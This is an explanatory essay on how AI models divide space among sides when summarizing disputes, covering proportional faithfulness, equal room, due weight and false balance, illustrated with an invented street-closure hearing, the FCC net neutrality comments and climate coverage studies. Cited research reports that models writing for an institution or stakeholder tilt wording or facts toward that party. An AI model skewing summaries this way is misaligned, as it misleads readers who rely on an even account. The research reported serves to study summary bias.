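# Faithfulness and balance when AI models summarize contested arguments

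## The choice a summary has to make

Large language models now write many summaries of disputes for people who will not read or hear the whole of them. The sources include parliamentary debates, public consultations, and product reviews and news articles that disagree with one another. A model can give each side the same share of space it had in the original, correct the proportions where they look skewed, or keep them and add a note on what is missing. People who study and build these systems disagree about which is right.

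The *source* is the text or texts that a model receives or finds to summarize. A *side* is the people or texts in a source that share a position on the disputed question.

### Why a summary cannot avoid emphasis

A summary has to choose what to keep because it is much shorter than its source. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models condense 90 meeting transcripts, averaging 10,837 words, into summaries of 10 to 200 words, so even the longest summaries had less than 2% as many words as the average meeting. The researchers inferred what the models treated as most important by reducing the word limit step by step and checking which questions about a document a reader could still answer. A model that summarized the same document five times kept largely the same content. However, its priorities matched those of human experts only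 weakly, and asking the model directly which topics mattered did not reveal them. The result suggests that models select content in a consistent way that nobody specified. It does not show which side of an argument a current model would favour, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and most of the documents were technical.

Leaving things out is not in itself a fault. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a summary of a football article that omitted some details but still received 5 out of 5 for consistency from human experts. They were rating *factual consistency*, which means that the source supports everything in the summary. Most automatic checks of summaries test for this property by starting from the sentences in the summary, so they don't detect omissions. A summary can therefore be "factually supported yet incomplete", in the words of *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes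 a way to detect omissions.

An omission does harm when it changes the reader's impression. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied news previews, meaning the headline and picture that social media users see before they open an article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that heavy-handed operations were hurting ordinary immigrants. Such previews can mislead even when they are factually correct. Models given both the preview and the article often missed the difference. A small model caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a version about thirty times larger caught 76%.

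Order and wording matter too. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *JANUS* in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour of an option and three against. They asked models to summarize the facts briefly, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment. The models rarely dropped unwelcome facts, but when writing for the institution they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and use kinder wording, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the same balance of facts in both conditions, but its wording moved about 0.2 towards the institution's goal on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), by contrast, models that wrote legal summaries for a particular stakeholder did change which facts and reasoning they included. Length may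 explain the difference, since a summary has room for six short facts but not for a whole court case.

A summary can also leave out who made a claim. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three families of models summarize about 2,000 news articles. The summaries often dropped the attribution from contested claims, so that what "police said" was stated as fact. The language models that judged the summaries differed widely in strictness, so the exact rate is uncertain. Dropping the attribution is a serious error in a summary of a dispute, because the attribution shows that a claim comes from one side.

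A model's habits of emphasis come from its training, which has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result is a *base model*, which continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or with rewards for answers that pass some test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that this later training turns "a predictive text model into an AI assistant" (quoted in Willison 2024). Developers also use written statements of the behaviour they want, such as *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, which has a central role in Anthropic's training. A model's lean towards one side could come from the writing it first learned from or from what its developers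 later rewarded.

### Rules for dividing the room

The *source proportions* are the shares of a source that belong to each side, counted in a stated unit such as speakers, words or distinct arguments. A summary has *proportional faithfulness* if it divides its space among the sides in the same proportions. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) described a version of this idea for social media posts, along with other notions of fairness, and did not recommend any one over the others.

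Later researchers chose to preserve the proportions of the source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call this rule "ratio fairness" and adopt it because, in their view, summarizing means compressing a text while following its original distribution. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) states that if 70% of the opinions in a source lean one way and 30% the other, a summary that splits evenly is not fair. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, count arguments instead of opinions, and consider it desirable for a summary to keep the ratio of arguments for and against a proposal. In one of their worked examples, supporting arguments make up a quarter of the arguments about a proposal in the debate,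 but all of the arguments about it in a summary that drops the objections.

*Equal room* is the rule that each side gets the same share of the summary, whatever its share of the source. Just mentioning a side is not enough. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), on summaries of political news, gives the example of a text that fails by describing the Democrats' infrastructure plan as comprehensive, detailed and worth $2 trillion, then adding that "Republicans also made a proposal." Quotation can tilt a text in the same way. One definition of bias in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) covers articles that quote one side by name and reduce the other to a single vague sentence.

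*Due weight* is the rule that a view gets space according to its evidence or its standing among reliable sources. Applying it requires knowledge from outside the text being summarized. The rule conflicts most sharply with giving each side equal space when one side is wrong about a fact. An even split then risks what journalists call *false balance*, the presentation of two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Researchers who want even treatment tend to exclude such cases. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes balanced summaries on yes/no questions, and they exclude questions like "Is the earth flat?" *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of equally, and as highly as possible. It limits the definition to disputes over values,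 such as whether to tax carbon, and excludes factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

A *flag* is a statement in or beside a summary about what the source or the summary leaves out. It differs from a simple report of numbers, which can go into the summary itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that language models can write "most" or "a few". A reader can then learn how large a side was even if the summary does not give it proportionate space.

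### An invented hearing

In an invented example, a city holds a hearing on closing a street to cars. Twenty people speak, 14 for the closure and 6 against. The two sides use the same number of words in total, so the average opponent speaks more than twice as long as the average supporter.

The supporters repeat three arguments: the closure would prevent injuries, make the air cleaner, and give children and older people room to walk, sit and play. The opponents offer five: deliveries would be harder, shops would lose customers, the bus would take longer, traffic would fill nearby streets, and the closure is unnecessary because no car has hurt anyone there in five years. One opponent makes this last claim, which the city's published injury counts contradict. No disabled resident speaks.

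| Unit | For | Against | Source proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 14 | 6 | 70% / 30% |
| Words | half | half | 50% / 50% |
| Distinct arguments | 3 | 5 | 37.5% / 62.5% |

All three counts are correct. In a 50-word summary, the opponents would get 15, 25 or about 31 words, depending on the count. Asking a model to keep the proportions does not tell it which count to use.

Li and colleagues discuss a similar case in their work on coverage, where 67% of a set of reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and spread over four topics. A summary that matched the 67/33 split would have to repeat itself, and they prefer one that covers nearly equal proportions of what each group wrote. That seems right for reviews, since a reader gains little from reading the same praise twice. It is less clear for a hearing, because the turnout of 14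 people in support of the closure is part of what happened, even if most of them had nothing new to add.

Here is a summary that keeps the proportions by speakers, with 35 words for the supporters and 15 for the opponents:

> Fourteen of the 20 speakers supported the closure. They said it would prevent injuries, make the air cleaner, and give children and older people room to walk, sit and play. Six opposed it, warning of harder deliveries, fewer customers for shops and more traffic nearby.

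A summary that corrects the proportions might give each side 25 words:

> Supporters said the closure would prevent injuries, make the air cleaner, and give children and older people room to walk. Opponents said it would make deliveries harder, take customers away from shops, slow the bus, and fill nearby streets with traffic.

And a summary that keeps the proportions and flags what is missing could repeat the proportional one and add a note:

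> Fourteen of the 20 speakers supported the closure. They said that it would prevent injuries, that the air would be cleaner, and that children and older people would have room to walk, sit and play. Six opposed it, warning of harder deliveries, fewer customers for shops and more traffic nearby.
>
> *Note: Both sides used equal numbers of words, and opponents raised five arguments to supporters' three. One opponent said that no car had hurt anyone there in five years; the city's injury counts contradict this. No disabled resident spoke.*

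The corrected summary follows the equal-room rule by giving each side 25 words, and the due-weight rule by dropping the opponents' fifth argument, which rests on a false claim. It omits the fact that supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, although including it would take only a few extra words. The proportional summary also omits the false claim, but only for lack of room. A reader who sees only the two summaries cannot tell that the claim was omitted for different reasons.

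The flag supplies most of what the other versions lack, but it adds 38 words to the original 50. It also has its own emphasis, because it singles out only the speaker who was wrong. A model could not write all of it from the transcript alone. The injury counts are in another document, and a reader would notice the absence of disabled residents only by asking who might have come. None of the three versions is a neutral default. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that AI systems cannot be truly politically neutral, and that developers should aim to approximate neutrality.

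### Four kinds of task

How much space a summary should give each side also depends on where the source came from. The simplest case is a single partisan document, such as a leaflet by opponents of the street closure, which gives all its space to one side. A one-sided summary works well for a reader who wants to know what the leaflet argues, but poorly for one who wants to know whether the closure is a good idea.

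When a transcript has many speakers, as the hearing's does, each of them has some claim to appear in the summary and to be represented correctly. *Coverage*, the share of a source's speakers, documents or arguments that the summary includes, therefore matters as well as proportion. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), a study of European Parliament debates, distinguishes two ways a summary can treat speakers unfairly. *Inclusion bias* is the systematic omission of what one group said. *Misrepresentation* is attributing to a speaker or side something it did not say, and the paper calls its systematic form hallucination bias. The paper gives the example of a toy debate about office spending, in which John wants more money for doughnuts and Paul thinks that a waste. A summary that swaps their positions misrepresents both men, even though it contains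 only opinions that somebody voiced.

When a summary draws on a fixed collection of documents, somebody has already chosen what the collection includes. Balepur and colleagues work with collections of about ten documents each. For one of their two datasets, they took the web pages that users of Debatepedia, a debate website, had cited for and against a proposition. On average, the larger side had 62% of the documents. That split reflects what the site's users chose to cite, and may not match how opinion or evidence divides. Balepur and colleagues score their summaries against both an even split and the collection's own split, and consider the even split more important for their purpose.

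In the remaining task, a user asks a question and the model has to find its own sources or answer from what it learned in training. Stray and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave AI models 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, on 20 divisive American issues, without supplying any documents, and had 7,434 people in the United States rate the answers. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph most often scored best on their measure of high and equal approval. Keeping the sources' proportions is a weak defence here, because the model helped create those proportions. If its search finds nine articles for closing streets to cars and one against, a nine-to-one summary is faithful to the articles, but the tilt may have come from the search.

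## The case for keeping the source's proportions

People who want proportional summaries start from the idea that a summary is an account of a text or an event. A summary of the hearing on the street closure should describe the hearing, and a reader who wants the model's view on whether the city should close the street can ask for it separately. Cunningham and colleagues hold this norm in their work on arguments in parliamentary debates, but they state it as an expectation without defending it at length. Much of its support comes from older kinds of reporting: press reports of parliament, official minutes, and government reports on public consultations.

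### A report that others can check

Anyone with the transcript of a hearing can check whether a summary keeps the hearing's proportions by counting the speakers or arguments. A summary that adjusts those proportions is harder to check, because the reader first has to know what the right balance is, and the two sides often disagree about that.

English libel law has a comparable standard for press reports of Parliament. Newspapers may repeat a legislator's damaging accusation if their report is "fair and accurate" and they act without malice. *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008) concerned a Sunday Times article that combined an MP's speech linking a businessman to IRA money with the newspaper's own investigation of the man's companies. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Arden held that a fair report can be selective, but that a newspaper loses its protection if it adds so much other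 material that the report is no longer fair. The Sunday Times kept its protection for the passages about the speech. The trial judge had found that readers could tell the MP's accusation from the newspaper's findings, and she agreed with his conclusion. By analogy, a language model would be free to add a correction if the reader can see where the report stops and the correction starts.

However, the law does not require reporters to measure proportions. In *Cook v Alexander* (1974), Lord Denning proposed judging a report by imagining how a member of the House would answer if asked what happened in the debate. The answer would be a sketch, "with more emphasis on one thing and less emphasis on another", according to what stuck in the member's memory. Such a member might give one good speech more room than five dull ones. So the legal standard supports fidelity to the event and forbids presenting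 the reporter's additions as part of it, but it gives only loose support to strict proportional faithfulness.

### The split as information

Often, a reader most wants to know how many people held each view. A council member who missed the hearing would want to know that 14 of the 20 speakers supported the closure, even if she had already thought of all their arguments.

The minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, follow this principle by describing support for a view with words such as "most", "several" and "a few". Josselyn and Meade (2017), in *The FOMC meeting minutes*, counted these words and called the minutes a key means of informing Congress and the public about the range of opinion among policymakers. The Federal Reserve's data for the same note (2017) show 152 such words in the minutes of 2005 and 563 in those of 2016. The share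 expressing consensus fell from 71% to 42%. Readers of the later minutes could therefore learn a good deal about how the committee divided. If the minutes had given each position equal room and left out these words, readers could not have distinguished a single dissenter from half the committee.

A summary can convey the source's proportions with a word like "most" or "few", without dividing its space in the same ratio. The argument for keeping those proportions is therefore a stronger reason to state them than to allocate space by them.

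### What the user asked for

A user who asks a model for a summary has not asked for its judgement of the dispute. If the user does ask which side is right, they know the answer is an opinion and can discount it or argue with it. A judgement built into the proportions of a summary is much harder to discount, because the user doesn't know it is there.

Cutting an argument matters more when the summary has more readers. An editor who trims an argument she finds weak affects the readers of one newspaper, and other newspapers may give the argument more room. A widely used model could make the same cut for nearly everybody. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). If officials used one model to summarize them all, a bias in how it weighs arguments could affect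 hundreds of policies at once. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar concern in their study of speakers in European parliamentary debates. They write that AI summaries can serve democratic accountability only if they do not systematically favour speakers by party, language or when they speak.

A model meant to keep its source's proportions will also make mistakes, and will repeat them just as widely. The defence is that people can find those mistakes by counting again, as British officials did when they tested an AI tool on a real consultation.

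### Consultation reports and the Consult tool

Government departments usually analyse consultations by counting. Officials read a sample of the responses, list the common themes, and then mark which themes each response contains. The final report gives the number of responses for each theme.

The UK government's Incubator for AI developed Consult, which automates both steps. Consult first produces a list of themes for each question from the full set of responses, and officials can edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to each response. Makinson and colleagues, who work at the incubator, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded. Six expert reviewers divided the responses among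 themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned.

The evaluation measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines two shares. *Precision* (P) is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and *recall* (R) is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult assigns theme A to a response and the reviewer chooses A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The average F1 across all responses was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases. Makinson and colleagues compare this with an earlier evaluation in which two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. Consult was therefore close to human agreement on this measure. However, the reviewers edited Consult's answers instead of starting from a blank form, which may have brought their answers closer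 to the tool's.

For proportional faithfulness, the totals matter more than the individual responses. The evaluation describes the rankings of themes as near-identical, and on average a theme moved by about one place or less. The example it gives in most detail is less reassuring:

| Question 2 | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Theme A | 318 (first) | 250 (second) |
| Theme B | 277 (second) | 329 (first) |

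Consult ranked the two most common themes in the wrong order, overcounting theme A by 27% and undercounting theme B by 16% compared with the reviewers. A minister asking for the public's main point on this question would have received a different answer from the tool than from the officials. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out, but reviewers removed theme A 84 times and added it only 16 times.

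Consult was worse than the reviewers at identifying points that its list of themes did not cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were errors or a way to mark a negative response, and the reviewers later thought that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before officials settled the final one. Even so, an argument missing from the final list gets a count of zero, however many people made it.

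The reviewers found all of these errors because they had the responses in front of them. Checking took a median of 23 seconds per response. The reviewers said they would prefer not to check everything in future, but wanted more confidence in the tool before they stopped.

### The choice of a counting unit

Critics of the norm can point out that a source's proportions depend on what one counts. The invented hearing, for example, had a different split for each of the three units.

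Analysts face the same choice in practice. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers split a theme about "all protected characteristics" (traits that equality law covers, such as age and disability) into a separate theme for each trait. This can turn one common theme into several rare ones that all rank lower, even though the public's responses haven't changed. Cunningham and colleagues leave a similar choice open. Their method can give more weight to arguments that speakers made more often, but in their tests they gave every argument from the debate the same starting weight.

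Defenders can reply that every rule for dividing space in a summary needs a unit. Giving each side equal space requires someone to decide how many sides there are. At the hearing, the shopkeepers worried about customers and the passengers worried about the bus could be one side or two. With proportional faithfulness, another person who knows the unit can at least reproduce the proportions, and the summary's purpose often narrows the choice of unit. For a consultation report, the unit is normally the response, and for a study of reasoning, it is the argument.

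This reply works only if the writer states whether the proportions are of speakers or of arguments. Otherwise, a model could favour either side of the street closure by choosing which to count, and still describe its summary as proportional.

### Flooded consultations

A source also reflects who took part, and people can manipulate that. In a well-known example from 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same. It asked the public for comments and received about 22 million.

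Many of the public comments on net neutrality were obviously copies. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, found that only 6% were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second, almost all in favour of net neutrality.

Which side had the majority depended on which comments an analyst counted. The first, second and last rows below come from *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, an analysis by the data consulting firm Emprata. Broadband for America, the industry group that commissioned the analysis, drew the third row's figure from it, according to Next TV's *Survey*.

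| Comments counted | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 60% | 39% |
| Without addresses from a disposable email service | 38% | 61% |
| Without comments deemed fake or unverifiable international ones | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Only comments that appear once | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A Stanford study that also removed form letters got nearly the same result as the last row. Its author read 1,000 comments, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal, according to Techdirt's *99.7% Of Original Comments Opposed FCC Repeal Of Net Neutrality* (2018).

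In 2021, the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million against it, and about 1.6 million more opposing it came from a source that investigators could not identify. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of fraud by the firms the campaign hired, but internal documents showed that the campaign hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

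A proportional summary of the 22 million comments would mainly have summarized these operations. It would have correctly reported majority opposition to the repeal, but partly by luck, because the two sides had similar numbers of fake comments. Subtracting the fake comments from Emprata's totals suggests that nearly all of the roughly 4 million genuine ones opposed the repeal, rather than 60%.

Defenders of proportions can draw a different lesson from the same figures, because an attempt to correct them made things worse. The comments from disposable email addresses looked suspicious, and virtually all of them opposed the repeal, so removing them seemed reasonable. The fake comments on the other side were harder to spot because the firms behind them had used real people's names and addresses. In the third row of the table, the filter dropped about 9.5 million comments against the repeal and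 only 578 for it. That left 8.6 million comments for the repeal, about as many as investigators later found to be fake. A model that had only the comments and some indication that they were unreliable could easily have made the same mistake. Investigators needed internal documents to establish what had happened, and their findings came out more than three years after the repeal.

On this view, the body that runs the consultation should remove fake responses before anyone writes a summary. The summary can then report the proportions of what remains and describe them as the views of those who responded. That is sensible, but it does not cover cases where the body has not removed the fake responses, or has done so badly. The FCC announced that it would dismiss most of the comments on net neutrality because too many were duplicates, according to the Benton Institute's *The FCC asked for net neutrality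 opinions, then rejected most of them*.

Another reply is that a consultation is not a vote. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, condemns fake comments but calls the alarm about them overwrought and argues that it rests on a misunderstanding of this kind of consultation. US agencies must consider the comments they receive, but they don't have to side with the majority. For an agency that wants reasons and evidence, it makes sense to count each distinct argument once, whether one person submits it or a million do.

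Counting arguments protects a summary against copied text, but it loses the information about how many people held each view, and preserving that information was one reason to keep proportions. It also offers less protection than it did in 2017. Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that investigators caught the fake comments because the operation was relatively crude, and that AI can produce genuine-seeming ones at scale. A campaign can now have a model write a different comment for each false name and invent a few new arguments.

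A source can be unrepresentative without any fraud, as when no disabled resident spoke at the invented hearing. A proportional summary of that hearing is accurate about the hearing but a poor guide to the city. Its defenders would say that the error is in reading it as one.

### One-sided documents

If a source gives only one side, a faithful summary passes on the slant. Defenders of keeping the source's proportions consider this correct, because a reader who wants to know what a partisan document argues needs to learn that it is partisan, which a summary in an even tone can hide.

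*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) gives some evidence from an experiment for SemEval, an annual competition for systems that analyse language. The team wanted a model to decide whether a news article cast a person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. One article, for example, said that Bill Gates "claimed" in a "carefully constructed interview" that his carbon footprint was not an issue. Before classifying the articles, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize them in two ways. One prompt asked it to describe the person's involvement, actions and framing in "a factual and neutral tone". The other told it to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself" and to write as if it were the original author.

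The model identified the role correctly 69% of the time from the neutral summaries, 95% from the summaries that preserved the framing, and 93% from the full articles. The neutral summaries omitted much of the evidence about the author's attitude, even though the prompt included an instruction to describe the framing.

The comparison probably overstates the second prompt's advantage. That prompt told the model to make the framing explicit, which may be why those summaries worked better than the articles themselves. A summary that exaggerates a slant isn't faithful either. The task also concerned one person or organisation per article, not the sides of a debate. The neutral prompt oddly barred the model from referring to "the article", which ruled out the simplest solution, a calm sentence stating that the article portrays Gates as a hypocrite. Neither prompt tested a summary that reports the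 slant and attributes it to the author.

Attribution resolves much of the objection. When summarizing the leaflet against the street closure, a model could explain that opponents of the closure wrote it, and that they warn of lost customers and slower buses. The summary would give all its space to the opponents' arguments, as the leaflet does, without adopting their view. The summaries from the second Fane prompt would be much riskier to give an ordinary reader, because they repeat the author's loaded language in what looks like the model's own voice.

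Under the repetition rule in English libel law, a person who repeats a libel, even accurately, is normally as responsible as the person who first made it. Fair reports of Parliament are an exception because the public needs to know what happens there. The argument for keeping a source's proportions seems to be limited in a similar way. It is strong for debates, hearings and consultations, where what people said matters even if they were wrong. It is weaker for a leaflet, which may matter to the reader only if its claims are true, and weaker still when the model chose the leaflet from search results.

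## The case for correcting an imbalance

A council member who reads a proportional summary of the street-closure hearing learns who came and what they argued, but not whether they were representative of the city or that one of them was wrong about the injury record. People who want a summary to fill such gaps have a different reader in mind, one who is trying to understand the question and for whom the hearing is only one piece of evidence.

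The equal-room rule and due weight lead to different corrections, which can conflict. Under the equal-room rule, the six opponents get as much space as the 14 supporters, because turnout is poor evidence of whose reasons are better. Under due weight, the claim that no car had hurt anyone on the street would get less space or none, because the evidence contradicts it. Equal room is meant to be fair to people who disagree, while due weight is meant to keep the summary accurate and can take space from a side of any size.

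### Maximum equal approval

A summary can give a side half the words and still treat it unfairly by including only its weakest arguments. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, has proposed judging balance by asking the sides themselves instead of counting words.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines neutrality as *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage should say so on every side. Stray rejects some simpler ideas of neutrality. A model trained to leave everyone's opinions unchanged would have to hide good arguments, because good arguments change minds. A model that made only true statements could still deceive people by choosing which ones to make.

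Stray and colleagues later put the idea in mathematical form. For a question with two sides, s₁(y) is the approval that answer y receives from one side, and s₂(y) is its approval from the other. They discard any answer if another does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The remaining answers form a *Pareto frontier*, where switching from one answer to another always lowers approval from one side. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between s₁(y) and s₂(y).

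Invented figures for three summaries of the hearing show why the definition needs both conditions:

| Summary | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional by speakers | 90% | 55% |
| Equal room | 72% | 70% |
| "Residents disagreed about the closure." | 40% | 40% |

The two sides approve of the one-sentence summary equally, but both prefer the equal-room version, which rules the one-sentence summary out. The proportional summary remains an option because supporters like it best, but the gap between the two sides' approval is 35 points, compared with 2 for the equal-room version, so the equal-room version is chosen. Judging by equality alone would have favored the empty one-sentence summary, and adding the two sides' approval together would have favored the proportional one.

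Stray and colleagues found a similar pattern with real answers in their American survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers written for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. These balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. For most people, then, approval fell only a little when the answer also included the other side. On abortion, however, approval among conservatives was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one written for their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side.

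This is good evidence that equal treatment can be popular, but it comes from answers to general political questions. A summary of a hearing also describes an event, and the 14 supporters might reasonably object if it made the two sides look the same size. The definition can accommodate that objection, since Stray and colleagues mention that someone could aim for approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, although they prefer equality.

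One of their reasons is that equality gives the smaller side more representation per person, and small groups often have less power. Another comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. A resident who didn't know which side of the street closure she would be on would have reason to want equal treatment for both. But if she knew how many people had turned out on each side, she might prefer to favor the 14, on the chance that she would be one of them.

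The definition also needs a way to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues assumed two sides per issue in their survey, but for general use they suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, the answer should include the position of any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With room for five positions, for example, a group needs a fifth of the population. The rule applies whether or not the position is plausible, and a fifth of a population can easily be wrong about a fact.

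### What "equally valid" concedes

Balepur and colleagues argue for even treatment because it helps readers make decisions. Somebody wondering whether law school is worth it should see the reasons on each side before choosing. In their task, a summary must draw on all the documents supplied and favour neither "yes" nor "no", both as a whole and within each paragraph. Without the paragraph requirement, a summary could be balanced overall but discuss jobs entirely from the optimists' side and costs entirely from the pessimists'.

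The task includes only questions whose "yes" and "no" perspectives are "equally-valid", which excludes questions such as whether the earth is flat. Whoever selects the questions must first judge from the evidence whether the two answers have comparable support. The case for giving both answers equal room therefore depends on a due-weight judgement.

A system could not make that judgement from the documents alone. Under the task's formal definition, a question is debatable if perspectives for "yes" and for "no" are both common in the documents. Ten web pages about the shape of the earth, five on each side, would meet that condition, and only outside knowledge would rule the question out. A harder case is the factual question "Do fires benefit forests?", from one of the two datasets that Balepur and colleagues used. Balanced treatment may still suit it, since the answer probably depends on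 the fire and the forest, but recognizing that requires some knowledge of ecology.

Researchers can choose which questions to test, but in ordinary use people can ask a model anything. The available tests of even treatment offer little guidance on what a model should do when one side is wrong. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned to test questions of value, questions of fact with a strong consensus, and policy questions that mix the two. The study that followed tested only policy questions driven by values.

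### False balance in climate reporting

Due weight owes much of its prominence to criticism of newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) argued that American reporters had misled the public about global warming by being even-handed. They found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, and analysed a random sample of 636. They relied mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as their standard for the science.

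Of the 340 articles about the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations explain it entirely. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science.

In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of articles emphasized human causes. Balanced accounts became the norm only from 1990, when the issue had grown more political and a small group of sceptics had begun to appear regularly in the news. The IPCC became more confident over the same period, so the coverage matched the science less closely.

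Boykoff and Boykoff trace the habit partly to the conditions of reporting. Drawing on earlier research, they describe balance as a substitute for checking. A reporter who has neither the time nor the training to test a scientific claim quotes somebody who disputes it. That keeps the reporter out of the argument, but it also presents experts as divided. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether readers believe this.

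The study's second count is much weaker evidence of bias. Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about how to respond to warming, and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. In a blog post, Inkstain (2008) accepts that the study found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that it conflates scientific findings with what ought to be done. Inkstain's earlier post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), was harsher and cited surveys in which the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite the coverage.

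The objection to the second count is sound. Climate scientists can estimate how much a cut in emissions would slow warming, but choosing between mandatory and voluntary cuts also depends on who should pay for them. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who called equal weight a fundamental check on bias in political and social stories and saw a problem only when reporters applied it to science. By his standard, the 53% is evidence of false balance, but the 78% mostly isn't.

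Coverage has changed a lot since then. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, repeated the count of articles about causes for 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 and kept the 2,662 that took some view of what causes climate change.

| How articles presented the causes | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
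|---|---|---|
| Mainly or only human | 41% | 90% |
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 53% | 6% |
| Mainly doubt about human causes | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the later study covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, which the earlier one left out. But both studies include the New York Times and the Washington Post, and in the later one only 7% and 4% of their articles, respectively, fell into the balanced category. McAllister and colleagues note that researchers were still citing the 2004 study frequently, often as evidence of a continuing problem, and conclude that it is time to stop making blanket statements of that kind.

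Their figures also show that some of the least accurate papers dismissed human causes or played them down more often than they gave false balance. Canada's National Post did so in 20% of its articles and balanced the two views in 9%. For the Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday, the figures were 19% and 9%. An even split between the two views would have improved many of those articles.

The recount shows the risk of correcting for false balance out of habit. A model that assumed recent newspaper coverage of climate science was falsely balanced, and adjusted its summaries to compensate, would be wrong about roughly nine articles in ten. But the recount leaves out arguments about policy, and McAllister and colleagues cite research suggesting that opponents of climate action have shifted from denying the science to undermining support for particular measures. An accurate balance is much harder to determine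 for policy arguments.

### Steve Jones and the BBC

The BBC had a similar problem. In 2010 its governing body, the BBC Trust, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage. His report, published in the Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), was mostly complimentary. His main criticism was that programme makers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions undue attention. He cited coverage of the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change.

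One of his examples bears directly on summaries. In 2009, hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of fraud. In 2010, an independent review found that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt and that their work did not undermine the IPCC's conclusions, but that they had not been open enough about how they presented some data. Most BBC news reports led with the lack of openness. In an item about the review on the programme *Newsnight*, a prominent opponent of climate science spoke first, last and longest, although the review had dismissed his claims.

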